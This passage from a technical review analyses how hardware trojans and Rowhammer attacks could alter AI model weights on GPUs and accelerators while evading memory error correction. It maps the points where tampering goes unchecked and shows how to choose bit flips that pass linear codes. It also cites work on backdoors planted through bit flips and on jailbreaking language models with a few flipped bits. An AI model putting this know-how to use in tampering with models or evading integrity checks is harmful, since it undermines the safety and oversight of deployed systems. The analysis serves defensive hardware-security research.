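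Error correction would still have repaired most of the damage, because most flips were isolated. The tested banks had about 189,000 flips in total, and more than 99 per cent of these were the only flip in their 16-byte block.

### GPUThor with error correction on

Lin and colleagues could repeat the test with error correction enabled only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that kept it off and did not let customers enable it. Operators have some reason to keep it off, since error correction takes up 6.25 per cent of memory and can slow a card by up to 10 per cent. But without it, even the crudest change to a weight would leave no trace in the card's error records.

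The protected memory produced 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent data corruption across four banks of the A6000. Hammering a bank took about a day, so detected errors occurred roughly once an hour.

Some press accounts misreport these results. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says that the 387 double flips occurred on cards with error correction on, and that the attack took over all four cards in that state. In the paper, those flips were counted with error correction off, and only the A6000 was tested with it on. CyberInsider (2026) reports one GPU reset every two hours, but the paper reports one every hour.

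The silent corruption followed the pattern of Hamming's eight-bit example. Three bits flipped in one unit, and the decoder wrongly flipped a fourth when it tried to repair the error. The card counted this as a corrected error, and the program kept running.

The detected errors were more visible, and an operator would have trouble overlooking them. After each one, the driver stopped every program on the card, and nothing could run there until a reset. The card then replaced the affected row with a spare. After the ninth such error in one bank, the card raised a fault flag that makes it eligible for return under NVIDIA's warranty policy. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

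However, detecting an error did not immediately stop programs from using the bad data. The decoder often attempted a repair even when it reported an uncorrectable error, which left the affected data with 2 to 13 wrong bits, about five on average. Programs on the GPU could read that data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver ended them. For a model in service, the outputs from those milliseconds would probably be lost in the crash, because the host cannot start new GPU work in that time. The delay was still long enough for Lin and colleagues to take control of the host computer when its memory isolation was off.

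They did this by corrupting page tables, the records that determine which memory a program may use, rather than weights. The single silent corruption was also enough, even with isolation on. Such access endangers weights more than a few flips would, because a program that can write anywhere in GPU memory can replace a weight with an ordinary write, and the controller then computes check bits that match the new value.

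### No flips in HBM

The attack produced no flips on the A30, the only HBM card that Lin and colleagues tested. The GPUHammer project also reports none on an A100. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA said the new patterns caused no flips on the HBM2e devices tested.

Lin and colleagues leave open whether HBM resists Rowhammer or only needs a more sophisticated attack. Either way, the result is evidence only about the cells and their defences against disturbance. Most large models run from HBM, and these experiments did not test the codes that protect them, because there were no errors to detect.

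The paper states that NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onwards still rely on correction at the SEC-DED level. This agrees with Ko and colleagues' description of the H100 but conflicts with the view that most HBM controllers use a CRC. Lin and colleagues did not measure a server card's code either, so the disagreement remains.

### NVIDIA's revised guidance

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, four days before the paper appeared. OSG (2026), whose members pool computers for research, summarised the guidance for its administrators. NVIDIA still recommends system ECC on every card that supports it, and now also recommends isolation that restricts which host memory a GPU can reach. It advises customers to monitor corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and row replacements, to review who shares each GPU, and to prefer data-centre products where they need more assurance.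 OSG warns administrators not to treat error correction alone as a complete defence, and says that a driver update cannot fully fix the problem.

Much of NVIDIA's advice is about hostile programs. Keeping untrusted users off a GPU prevents them from hammering its memory, but it doesn't remove a trojan that was in the memory when the GPU arrived. Host isolation protects the computer around the GPU rather than the weights inside the GPU. Error correction and monitoring are the measures most relevant to tampering by a trojan.

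### How few flips change a model

The number of flips matters because each one gives the code a chance to detect an error. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, gave an early measure of how few an attacker needs. They searched the 88 million weight bits of an image classifier for those whose reversal would plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. With 84 flips, the network assigned 92 per cent of test images carrying the pattern to a class of the attacker's choice. Accuracy on ordinary images fell for every target class, but in the mildest case only from 91.9 to 91.68 per cent, so a routine accuracy test might not reveal the change.

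The search required complete knowledge of the network but not of its training data. It also relied on the assumption that Rowhammer could flip whichever bits the search selected. That assumption is generous for Rowhammer but more reasonable for a circuit built to change particular bits.

Later attacks need fewer flips. The Hacker News describes OneFlip, an attack from George Mason University that changes a network's behaviour by flipping a single bit in its weights. Lin and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025), which reports jailbreaking language models with at most 25 targeted flips. A jailbreak makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

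Random flips are far less efficient. The worst accuracy losses that Xie and colleagues measured came from flipping one exponent bit in a thousand, which is eight million flips for a model with a billion bfloat16 weights, each with eight exponent bits. The comparison with chosen flips is inexact because lost accuracy and lost refusals are different kinds of harm. Still, an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can clearly do serious harm with very few of them.

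Error correction can detect an attack that flips only a few bits. Twenty-five flips scattered through billions of weights would almost certainly fall in 25 different codewords, and SEC-DED would repair every one. To survive through miscorrection, each flip would need at least two more in its codeword, bringing the total to about 75.

That is still a tiny number, but it is far more than Rowhammer achieved on the protected A6000, where four banks yielded one triple flip, in a place the attackers did not choose. On this evidence, Rowhammer could not directly make 25 chosen changes to weights under SEC-DED. An attacker would do better to take over the machine first, as Lin and colleagues did.

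### From Rowhammer to trojans

If software can silently corrupt memory protected by SEC-DED, a trojan can too, because the syndrome depends only on which bits flipped. A trojan that flipped the same three bits in that A6000's memory cells would cause the same false repair, and one that flipped the same pairs of bits would trigger the same alarms.

The rates do not carry over. If *n* flips land at random among *N* units, the expected number of triples (units with three flips) is about *n*³/6*N*², which gives *n*/3*N* triples for each double. With the A6000's figures, that is one triple for every 1,800 doubles. Lin and colleagues found triples more often than this. They saw two triples and 306 doubles on the A5000, and one triple against 94 detected errors on the protected A6000, but three events are too few to establish a rate. Either way, an attacker who simply hammers the memory will normally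 crash the GPU many times before causing one silent corruption.

A patient Rowhammer attacker can find useful combinations of bit flips without triggering uncorrectable errors. Lin and colleagues describe a search that does this in about four days on the A6000. But it can only find combinations that the memory's weak cells can produce. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 had flips in positions that suited the takeover. Flips also depend on the data in memory, and one pattern of ones and zeros accounted for more than half of all the flips observed.

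A trojan's designer chooses which bits to flip and can avoid the pairs that cause crashes, so the 94 crashes that accompanied one silent error don't show how much warning a trojan would give. The absence of crashes is some evidence against a Rowhammer campaign, but much weaker evidence against a trojan.

The physical defences do not carry over to trojans either. Refreshing memory three times as often stopped Phoenix because it restored the charge in cells before they changed value. If a trojan has already changed a cell, a refresh preserves the false value. Circuits that count row accesses would also miss a trojan that changes bits without accessing any row unusually often.

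A Rowhammer attacker has one advantage over a trojan's designer, because the attacker works on a finished machine and can study its memory, learn where data sits, and try again after a failure. A trojan's designer may have to finalize the circuitry before the model exists, so the attacks that need 84 or 25 flips show only what a trojan could achieve if it received its targets later. Cruder changes, made without those targets, might require more flips and give the error-correcting codes more chances to detect them.

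The threshold of three flips is also specific to SEC-DED. In HBM3, a trojan in the memory cells would have to get past the stronger on-die code and then the controller's code. Its designer could look for flips that do so, but there is no Rowhammer example yet, because neither GPU study produced any flips in HBM.

All these experiments also favour the codes, because Rowhammer changes bits in the memory cells and leaves the encoders and decoders working as designed. A trojan may alter a weight elsewhere on its route, including after the controller has checked it. Even a code that caught every Rowhammer flip would miss a change made after that check.

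## Trojans that act where no code is being checked

A trojan's designer can place it anywhere on the path that weights take from the model file to the arithmetic units, and parts of that path are not protected by any error-checking code.

Error correction misses a trojan that acts before the encoder or after the decoder because the syndrome is zero in both cases. Let *d* be the true bits of a weight, *d′* the false bits that the trojan substitutes, and *E*(*d*) the codeword that the encoder makes from *d*. If the trojan acts before the encoder, the decoder later receives *E*(*d′*), and *HE*(*d′*) = 0 because everything an encoder produces is a codeword. If the trojan acts after the decoder, the decoder has already received *E*(*d*), and *HE*(*d*) = 0 for the same reason.

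A trojan outside the span could therefore replace all 256 bits of a read without causing even a corrected error. A stronger code doesn't help, because the argument holds for any *H*.

A change made before encoding is stored tampering, so comparing the weights with a master copy can reveal it. That comparison will usually miss read-time tampering, where the change is made after decoding.

### Nine positions on the route

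The table shows a weight's path from HBM into an accelerator that has its own memory controller, for a trojan that changes data bits but not check bits. "Detects" means the code finds a mismatch, apart from the miscorrections and missed parity errors described earlier. "Not yet computed" means the encoder will compute check bits from the altered weight, so they will match it. "Already checked" means the decoder has finished with the word. The last column covers any parity or error-correcting code inside the accelerator.

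| Where the weight changes | On-die code | Link parity | System code | On-chip code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell array | detects | not yet computed | detects what the die leaves uncorrected | not yet computed |
| Output of the on-die decoder | already checked | not yet computed | detects | not yet computed |
| Base die, before its interface | already checked | not yet computed | detects | not yet computed |
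| Link circuitry | already checked | detects | detects | not yet computed |
| Controller, before decoding | already checked | already checked | detects | not yet computed |
| Controller, after decoding | already checked | already checked | already checked | detects only if its span starts inside the controller |
| Cache | already checked | already checked | already checked | detects, if the cache has one |
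| Weight buffer | already checked | already checked | already checked | detects, if the buffer has one |
| Arithmetic unit | already checked | already checked | already checked | already checked |

If a trojan can't supply matching check bits, whether memory error correction can expose it depends mainly on whether it alters the weights before or after the controller's decoder checks them. After the decoder, detection depends on whether the accelerator's designer included other codes.

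A trojan at the output of the on-die decoder could also falsify the severity signal that an HBM3 die sends with each read, reporting a word as error-free after altering it. The controller's own check doesn't use that signal, so it would still find the mismatch. But a clean report with a failed check would not prove tampering, because a broken via would produce the same result.

### Trojans in the DRAM

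In *TrappeD*, Nagarajan, De and colleagues (2020) designed trojans for the circuitry around DRAM cells, assuming that a foundry would insert them by altering the chip's layout. Some make cells lose their charge too early, turning ones into zeros. In circuit simulations, 4.8 per cent of cells failed this way at a mild setting and 43.6 per cent at a stronger one.

Error correction would expose this trojan almost at once. If half the bits are ones and cells fail independently, even the mild setting would corrupt about seven bits in each 304-bit HBM word and leave only one word in 1,800 intact. The wrong bits would nearly always fall in several symbols, more than the on-die code can repair. Nagarajan and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that with error correction in place an attempt to inject false data fails and the attacker can only disable the memory, unless the trojan also alters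 the check bits.

Other trojans in the paper copy data from one row of cells to another. This is harder for a code to detect than scattered failures. If the check bits are in the same row as the data, they are copied too, and every word in the destination row is a valid codeword in the wrong place. The paper's proposed defence would detect the copy because it keeps the check bits in a separate memory, small enough to inspect thoroughly, where they would still match the row's old contents.

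The evidence for these designs is limited. Nagarajan and colleagues discuss error correction but left it out of their simulations. They ran their system-level test on an emulator of a small open-source processor with external DRAM, where the trojan leaked a secret number from one address to another but did not alter a neural network. The trojan's trigger was in the processor's cache and its payload was in the DRAM, so the attack as tested requires access to two chips, which usually come from different companies. A data-centre GPU with HBM has similar memory cells but different error-correcting codes, and the paper does not measure how those codes would respond.

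### Trojans in the memory controller

All traffic between an accelerator and its memory passes through the memory controller, and the codes cover only part of the controller's circuitry. In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (DATE 2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues presented a trojan placed in the controller. They assumed that the accelerator's maker had bought the controller's design from an outside supplier. The trojan is triggered by a specially patterned input image and then zeroes some of the data on its way to memory.

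Those data are feature maps, the intermediate results that an image network passes from one layer to the next. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, a journal version of the same work, that the trojan leaves the weights undamaged because they are only read. The design is still relevant because weights pass through the same controller, where a trojan could alter them too.

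The outcome depends on whether the zeros enter before or after the encoder, but neither paper mentions error correction, so neither specifies this. If they enter before it, the controller computes check bits for the zeros and later checks find no mismatch. If they enter after it and replace only data bits, the next read will usually fail the check, and the trojan could set off constant errors. A trojan that also cleared the check bits would pass in any plain linear code, since *H* times a word of zeros is zero.

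The journal version adds an attack on data that the controller reads from memory. When the trojan is triggered, it blanks out part of the input image and inserts a small patch designed to make the network choose the attacker's class. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on the four models used to design the patch, and more than 60 per cent of the time on four others. If the trojan alters the data after the controller's decoder, the attack would correspond to the sixth row of the table.

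The 2019 paper reports that the trojan occupies 0.088 per cent of the controller's area. This figure compares a trojan of about 798 square micrometres, synthesised for a 28-nanometre process, with a simulated 22-nanometre controller of 0.904 square millimetres. Using different processes exaggerates the trojan's share. If area shrinks with the square of the feature size, the share on a common process would be nearer 0.05 per cent. The version that inserts patches is larger, at 0.24 per cent of the controller.

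A small trojan is hard to find by inspection, but firing at the wrong time can also expose it. With one pattern check, about one in 5,000 ordinary photographs triggered this trojan. With two checks, none of the 1.28 million photographs in the test did.

The researchers wrote the circuit in a hardware description language to estimate its size, but they emulated the damage in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. They did not run a network on an accelerator that contained the trojan. They targeted accelerators that process images layer by layer and have a few hundred kilobytes of on-chip memory. A data-centre GPU has far larger caches and different traffic when it serves a language model, so the exposed position in the controller would carry over, but their way of recognising an input image would not carry over directly.

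### Replacing weights inside the accelerator

The trojan that comes closest to altering weights during a memory read acts just after the read. In *Evil from Within*, presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2024, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues modified a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx so that it replaced a few weights as they entered its on-chip buffer. The accelerator had already fetched those weights from external memory, so any error-correcting code on that memory would already have been checked.

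Warnecke and colleagues made the trojan programmable, so its designer doesn't need to know the target weights in advance. The attacker inserts a dormant circuit during design or manufacture, later obtains a copy of the model from a device in use, calculates which weights to change, and loads the replacements. The trojan then acts only when the accelerator runs that model.

The test case was a network that recognises traffic signs. With 30 weights replaced, it classified 78 per cent of stop signs with a particular sticker as right-of-way signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94 per cent, the same as that of the unaltered network after conversion to the accelerator's 8-bit format. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24 per cent and added no clock cycles.

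The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069 per cent of the model's parameters. That share fits the network's last layer, which has about 44,000 weights and is the only layer the search changed. The whole network has more than 14 million weights, so the attack alters a much smaller share of the model than the abstract suggests.

Warnecke and colleagues do not mention memory error correction, but it would detect no error because the true weights in memory still match their check bits. An error-correcting code on the on-chip buffer wouldn't help either if its encoder sat at the buffer's entrance, because it would compute check bits from the replacement weights. A hash of the model file or of the copy in external memory would also match, because both remain correct.

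This design is the best tested in one respect, because the altered accelerator ran on real hardware. The researchers used a Xilinx development board with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry the user can reconfigure. This made the test easier, because they loaded the false weights by updating the FPGA's configuration and did not have to build the separate channel that a trojan in a fixed chip would need. They argue that the attack would transfer to fixed chips and say Google's TPU has a similar architecture, but they did not test any fixed chip.

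The Xilinx design resembles a data-centre GPU less closely. It has one engine that loads weights for a single network, and the trojan uses memory addresses to recognise when to act. A GPU moves weights through several levels of cache for many programs, and a model's addresses may change each time an operator loads it. A language model is also much larger than a sign classifier. These differences would complicate the trojan, but a memory code still would not cover the change it makes to the weights.

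### Altering the result and leaving the weights alone

A trojan can have the same effect as a changed weight while leaving the weights alone. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) demonstrated this with FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA. The trojan sits in the last layer that does arithmetic, where the network computes a score for each possible answer. After a set number of inputs, it alters those scores without changing the trained model or any of its weights.

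The score for class *k* in such a layer is

*y<sub>k</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>ki</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>k</sub>*,

where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the layer's inputs, the *w<sub>ki</sub>* its weights and *b<sub>k</sub>* a constant called the bias. One version of the trojan adds a fixed amount to a chosen score, which has exactly the same effect as adding it to *b<sub>k</sub>*. Another exchanges two scores, as if someone had swapped two rows of the weight matrix along with their biases. The user gets the answers of a tampered model, while every stored number is correct and every check on those numbers succeeds.

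Ahmed and colleagues ran the altered circuits on a small FPGA board. In the most severe version, which stays active once triggered, accuracy fell from 92.96 to 10.12 per cent on handwritten digits and from 84.19 to 10 per cent on small colour photographs. Both tasks have ten classes, so the networks did no better than guessing. Across all versions, the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.9 to 82.84 percentage points, and speed hardly changed. The compiler's tests missed the trojan because they supply one input at a time and reset the circuit after each, so the trojan's count never reached the number that triggers it.

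The trojan responds to the number of inputs, not their content, which makes it cruder than a typical backdoor. The researchers list input-dependent triggers as future work. On the smaller network, it also used up to 6.71 per cent more of one type of logic, far more than the other designs here, although a buyer would need a clean version to detect the increase. The attacker has to control part of the compiler's software, and nobody compiles a data-centre GPU around one finished network in this way. A trojan could still occupy the same position in other hardware, because the arithmetic units of any processor come after its memory checks.

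*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a slower attack on the same position. A malicious foundry or design supplier tampers with the units that multiply weights by inputs and add up the products, so that these units wear out faster than normal. The chip passes its tests after manufacture and begins to make errors later. Memory error correction cannot detect these errors, because the weights arrive intact and the unit then miscalculates.

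### Check bits computed from false weights

Most of the trojans described so far that act outside the codes' spans do so after a check. A change made before encoding can be hidden just as well. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) built an attack that works both before encoding and after a check.

Before deployment, the attacker adjusts the weights of at most three neurons, the network's basic units, so that they produce unusually large values when an image contains a certain mark. When the victim loads the model, the memory controller computes check bits from the adjusted weights, so the bits match the weights on every later read.

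Circuits in the accelerator cause the harm by detecting the large values and then altering the output scores. On ordinary hardware, the adjusted model is harmless even when the mark is present. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the simplest version misclassified every marked image in all four test datasets, while the adjusted model without the malicious chip misclassified fewer than one per cent. Two tools for finding tampered models did not flag the adjusted model, because they look for a mark that changes the model's answer, and the model alone still answers correctly.

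Only a comparison with a copy of the weights from before the adjustment would reveal the first half of the attack. Amgain and colleagues consider two scenarios. In one, the victim trained the model and still has such a copy. In the other, the victim downloaded the model after the attacker had altered it, so even the victim's master copy contains the altered weights.

The tests covered image classifiers, and the paper focuses on custom chips for small devices rather than GPUs. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the method of watching internal values to work for language models on custom accelerators, though the effects on the output would differ. That work is still in progress.

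A trojan can also get false weights encoded without touching the model file. During the initial load, it can change a weight in the controller after the weight arrives but before the encoder computes its check bits. The memory then stores a false weight with check bits that match it. The trojan needs to act only once and could stay dormant for the rest of the chip's life, while the memory system preserved the false weight and even repaired it whenever a stray particle flipped one of its bits. However, because the false weight is now in memory, anyone who compares the memory with the original model can find it.

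### Codes inside the processor

One objection, based on the last column of the table, is that checking may continue after the memory controller's check. Caches in server processors and data-centre GPUs commonly have their own parity or error-correcting codes. If a trojan flipped a single bit in a protected cache, the cache's decoder would detect it just as a memory decoder would.

Such a code protects a weight only while it is in the cache. The weight is encoded when it enters and decoded when it leaves, so the wires between caches and the path to the arithmetic units may have no protection. In the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, the false weights would already be in place when the data reached the buffer. On-chip codes therefore force a trojan to act between storage arrays. This is a real restriction, but a designer with access to the processor's circuitry can still put a trojan there.

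To close the gaps, a chip's designer has to make the spans overlap. If a second encoder computes new check bits only after the first decoder has finished with a weight, a trojan between them can change the weight unnoticed, however strong both codes are. When the second encoder computes the new check bits before the first decoder has finished, every point on the weight's path lies inside at least one span.

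Some memory controllers use parity to protect data after it leaves the error-correcting decoder. AMD's *Data Path Error Protection* (2025), a page from the guide to the HBM controller in its programmable chips, describes parity that covers reads from the HBM to the point where the controller hands data to the chip's internal bus. A change between the decoder and that point would disturb the parity, and the controller would return an error with the data. If set to retry the read, the controller reports an error only if no attempt produces data with correct parity.

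The arrangement for writes deals with the false weight that gets valid check bits during loading. If the controller finds a parity error in data moving through its circuits towards memory, it deliberately corrupts the data further so that the error-correcting code will fail when the data is read. This exposes a change that would otherwise have been silent, but the error is reported only when the weight is next read, which may be long after the change.

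A trojan that flipped two bits covered by the same parity bit would pass the parity check. The protection also ends at the internal bus, before the data reaches any cache, buffer or arithmetic unit. AMD documents this protection for its programmable chips, but GPU makers publish too little about their controllers for a buyer to know whether they have it too.

Designers could add codes elsewhere. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) proposes a checker that uses error-correcting codes to detect trojans in a RISC-V processor while they run. It targets trojans that insert malicious instructions, but the approach might also suit weights, which, like instructions, should not change between loading and use. The volume of data would make this difficult, because a checker on the HBM4 link described by Yogananda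 and Li would have to keep up with about two terabytes a second from each stack.

### Access to the memory and access to the processor

The positions in the table are in parts from different suppliers, which makes error correction more useful than the argument about spans suggests. In today's usual layout, the memory's maker supplies everything from the cells to the base die's interface, and the accelerator's maker supplies the rest, starting with the second interface. The controller's decoder is therefore in the accelerator maker's chip and checks data that has passed through the memory maker's parts.

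An attacker who can tamper only with the memory cannot act after that check. They must either find bit flips that the system code miscorrects or misses, or supply matching check bits. The foundry in *TrappeD* is such an attacker, which explains why Nagarajan and colleagues regard altered check bits as the way around error correction. System ECC therefore gives some protection to a buyer who trusts the accelerator but doubts the memory.

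The trojans that avoid the check entirely all need access to the processor or to the tools that produce its circuits. Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker supplies the controller's design. Warnecke and colleagues consider the accelerator's designer, suppliers and manufacturer as possible attackers, who must also access the finished device later to load the false weights. Ahmed and colleagues assume a rogue employee or a compromised compiler. These requirements are demanding, and an attacker who can plant a trojan in a DRAM die doesn't necessarily meet them.

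Memory error correction offers very little against someone with that access, though, because the decoder and the registers that count its errors are part of the chip under suspicion. A trojan there could alter weights after the check or prevent the check from reporting anything.

The separation between suppliers is not permanent either. One foundry may manufacture both the base die and the accelerator. Yogananda and Li found it commercially attractive to move the complete memory controller into the base die, but this would put the decoder on the memory supplier's side. A trojan in the base die could then alter data after the decoder had checked it. Buyers who rely on system ECC as an independent check on their memory would lose that check, unless the accelerator's designer added another for arriving data, using check bits that the base die could not recompute.

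## Trojans that supply matching check bits

A trojan inside a protected span can still deliver false weights if it also changes the check bits to match. The decoder then receives a valid codeword and computes a syndrome of zero, as it does when a trojan acts outside every span. This matters most for a trojan in the memory, because the controller checks the data after it has passed through everything the memory's maker supplies.

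A trojan can supply matching check bits only if its designer knows the error-correcting code and the trojan can change all the necessary bits within the memory's timing limits. The data must also have no other protection, such as encryption.

### Codewords as invisible changes

Kim and colleagues note that most memory systems use linear codes, which are fast and need little hardware. In a linear code, adding two codewords bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another codeword. If the memory holds *c* and a trojan adds a codeword *v*, then

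*H*(*c* + *v*) = *Hc* + *Hv* = 0.

A set of bit flips gives a zero syndrome, and so goes undetected, exactly when the flipped positions match the ones in a nonzero codeword.

The earlier example with Hamming's eight-bit code illustrates this. The stored word was 01111000, for the data 1100. When positions 5, 6 and 7 flipped, the decoder "repaired" position 4, delivered 1011 and recorded a corrected error. If a trojan also flips position 4, the word arrives as 01100110. Checks A and C each cover two ones, check B covers four, and the whole word contains four. Every count is even, so the decoder delivers the same false 1011 but logs no error.

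These four flips pass the check whatever the data is, because the pattern that marks them, 00011110, is itself the codeword for 0111. Adding it to any codeword gives another codeword. For example, adding it to 11111111, the codeword for 1111, gives 11100001, the codeword for 1000. The trojan therefore doesn't have to read the data before changing it.

The trojan must flip the right four bits, because only 14 of the 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight pass the check. The decoder reports the other 56 as uncorrectable errors. An attacker who picked four positions at random would avoid detection one time in five, but knowing *H* would let them choose a set that always passes.

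### One weight among sixteen

The same reasoning applies to a 32-byte read from HBM, which holds sixteen 16-bit weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>16</sub>, and 16 check bits, *r*. Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, in *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, the paper behind the ECCploit attack, describe how a linear encoder works. Each data bit has a fixed pattern of check bits, and the encoder adds up the patterns of all the data bits that are 1. Grouped by weight, this is

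*r* = *P*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *P*<sub>16</sub>*w*<sub>16</sub>,

where each *P<sub>j</sub>* is a grid of 16 by 16 zeros and ones. Suppose that a trojan changes the fifth weight by flipping the bits marked in *δ*. The check bits that match the new data are

*r*′ = *r* + *P*<sub>5</sub>*δ*.

*P*<sub>5</sub>*δ* doesn't depend on the other fifteen weights or on the old value of the fifth. Some CRCs add a constant to the check bits, but it appears in both *r* and *r*′ and cancels out. The designer can therefore calculate *P*<sub>5</sub>*δ* in advance and build it into the circuit.

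One widely published 16-bit CRC uses the generator *x*<sup>16</sup> + *x*<sup>12</sup> + *x*<sup>5</sup> + 1. If the encoder takes the highest bit of each weight first, flipping the top exponent bit of the last weight in the block changes seven check bits. A trojan that flips all eight bits turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and leaves the syndrome at zero, whatever the other weights are.

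A random change is much less likely to escape detection, since a thorough scramble passes a 16-bit check only about once in 65,536 attempts. Palumbo and Salvador, discussing false alarms in their trojan checker, say the probability that an alteration "coincidentally results in a valid parity match" is negligible. That is fair for a random change, but 2<sup>256</sup> − 1 changes pass the check, one for every false content the block could hold, and a designer who picks one of them succeeds every time. Using 32 check bits would reduce the random change's chance to one in 4.3 billion but would not affect the chosen change.

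More check bits help when the number of flips is limited. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) reports Rowhammer patterns that flip up to seven bits in an eight-byte chunk, and calculates that a code would need at least seven check symbols per chunk to detect that many. A trojan is not limited in the number of bits it can flip. However, the same work notes that an attacker who wants to change one particular data bit must know the parity-check matrix to determine which bits to flip.

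### Knowledge of the code

Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) write in *TPAD*, which describes a defence for chips made by untrusted foundries, that error-detecting codes "can be compromised if the code construction is known". The designer of a trojan in a DRAM die can easily learn the on-die code, because its encoder and decoder are part of the layout being altered. The controller's code is harder to learn because it is in another company's chip.

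Cojocar and colleagues worked out the memory controller codes of one AMD and three Intel server processors, after finding the vendors' patents and public documents incomplete and not fully accurate. They relied on the codes being linear, which means that when a single bit is wrong, the syndrome equals that bit's column of *H*. Injecting errors one bit at a time therefore reveals the matrix. They also used one machine to read check bits that another had left in memory.

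Kamadan and colleagues did the same for two later generations of Intel server processors by recording traffic on the memory bus with a logic analyser. The code they found has a minimum distance of four, so some sets of four bit flips go undetected. Their matrices are public in *USENIX Security '25 ECC.fail Artifacts* (2025). Recovered codes are also easy to reuse. For example, *HammerSim* (2026), a simulator for Rowhammer research, includes a decoder based on the work of Cojocar and colleagues.

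On-die codes are harder for an outsider to recover because the die outputs neither its check bits nor its syndromes. *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* recovers them by provoking false repairs. The researchers wrote test patterns in which only certain cells held charge, then stopped refreshing the memory for several minutes at about 80 °C, which can change the value of charged cells only. If a bit flipped in an uncharged data cell, the decoder must have flipped it, and that cell's column of *H* must equal the syndrome of the real errors. A solver program then searched for a matrix consistent with all the false repairs. The search took a median of 57 hours for codes with 128 data bits.

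They applied the method to 80 LPDDR4 chips from three manufacturers. The code appeared to be the same across chips of the same model but to differ between manufacturers. No manufacturer would confirm the results, and the researchers withheld the codes for confidentiality. The main evidence for the method's accuracy is a simulation in which it recovered all 115,300 codes tested. Those codes correct a single bit, so the result doesn't directly cover the symbol code in HBM.

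None of this work recovers the controller code of a GPU with HBM, where the memory wires run inside the package and a logic analyser can't easily reach them. The GDDR6 code of NVIDIA's workstation cards is known only from outside analysis, which Lin and colleagues rely on. A designer at the memory's maker can observe more than these researchers, because the stack receives both the data and the check bits of every write. If the code is linear and has 256 data bits, the designer can work it out from 256 linearly independent blocks of data and their check bits. The claim that designers can know the code is therefore well supported for server processors and plausible for HBM accelerators.

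### Codes chosen after manufacture

The code would be better hidden if it were chosen only after the chip left the factory. Wu and colleagues propose error-checking circuits with many small switches. The chip's owner sets the switches after manufacture, which selects one code at random from a very large number. A foundry that inserts a trojan then doesn't know which changes will pass the check.

With *r* check bits, such a code misses about one in 2<sup>*r*</sup> of the changes that flip many bits. The researchers built a programmable chip with three check bits for each group of input wires and emulated attacks on the wires. The chip detected 87.5 per cent of these attacks, or seven in eight, as the theory predicts. In simulated attempts to deduce the switch settings from the circuit, comparing wire lengths was no better than guessing. Even an attacker who could guess each switch with 95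 per cent confidence would get all 64 right less than 4 per cent of the time.

How much chip area the code adds depends on what it protects. It added 15 per cent to the programmable chip, but between 114 and 165 per cent to a small processor whose logic also had to be checked.

Linearity also weakens this defence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a trojan could store the words it sees and solve the equations for the code while the chip is running, but they expect an inspection after manufacture to find the extra circuitry. For a code of HBM's size, storing 256 blocks with their check bits would take about 8.7 kilobytes, much more than the fixed pattern needed when the designer knows the code in advance.

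Wu and colleagues mention that a nonlinear code can detect a larger share of changes that flip many bits, but takes up more chip area. In such a code, the matching change to the check bits generally depends on the rest of the data, so a fixed pattern would often fail. A trojan built with knowledge of the code would have to read the whole block and re-encode it.

### Access to the check bits

In HBM, the check bits are usually close to the data. Murdock describes two extra wires for every 32 data wires, which carry the controller's 16 check bits in the same transfer as the 32 bytes they protect. The die also stores the check bits with the data. A trojan in the base die or on the data path beneath a bank group could therefore reach both.

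Server memory modules spread each word over several chips, and many servers use a code that can repair any damage confined to one chip. Under such a code, no change within a single chip can turn one codeword into another, because the decoder would then be unable to tell which was the original. A trojan in one chip therefore can't supply matching check bits, however well its designer knows the code. Kim and colleagues observe that HBM lacks this protection because it draws all the data for a channel from one device.

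Storing HBM's check bits elsewhere would not solve the problem. A 16-bit CRC detects any change confined to one 16-bit weight, because it catches every error burst of up to 16 bits. But a trojan can cancel the effect on the check bits by also changing a second weight in the same block, so the original check bits still match. For each choice of second weight, exactly one change works. That change does some unplanned damage to the second weight, which a designer might reduce by spreading the compensating flips over the low-order bits of several weights.

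A trojan can get matching check bits more easily by changing a weight before it reaches an encoder, so that the system computes the check bits from the altered weight. A trojan placed there needs no information about the error-correcting code. The physical arrangement of HBM very likely gives a trojan in the base die access to the right bits, although no experiment has shown a trojan using that access.

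### Time and circuitry

Memory has tight timing limits, so a trojan that delays data may cause errors that reveal it. The delay depends on what the trojan has to compute. A trojan that always flips the same bits needs one gate on each affected wire (eight wires in the CRC example) and a signal that turns those gates on.

A trojan that sets a weight to a particular value must also compare the current value with the desired one to find *δ*, then work out the change to the check bits. At most, it would have to encode the whole block again. Kim and colleagues put the time for encoding or decoding a CRC at under a nanosecond, compared with 2 nanoseconds for HBM4's on-die encoder and 5 for its decoder.

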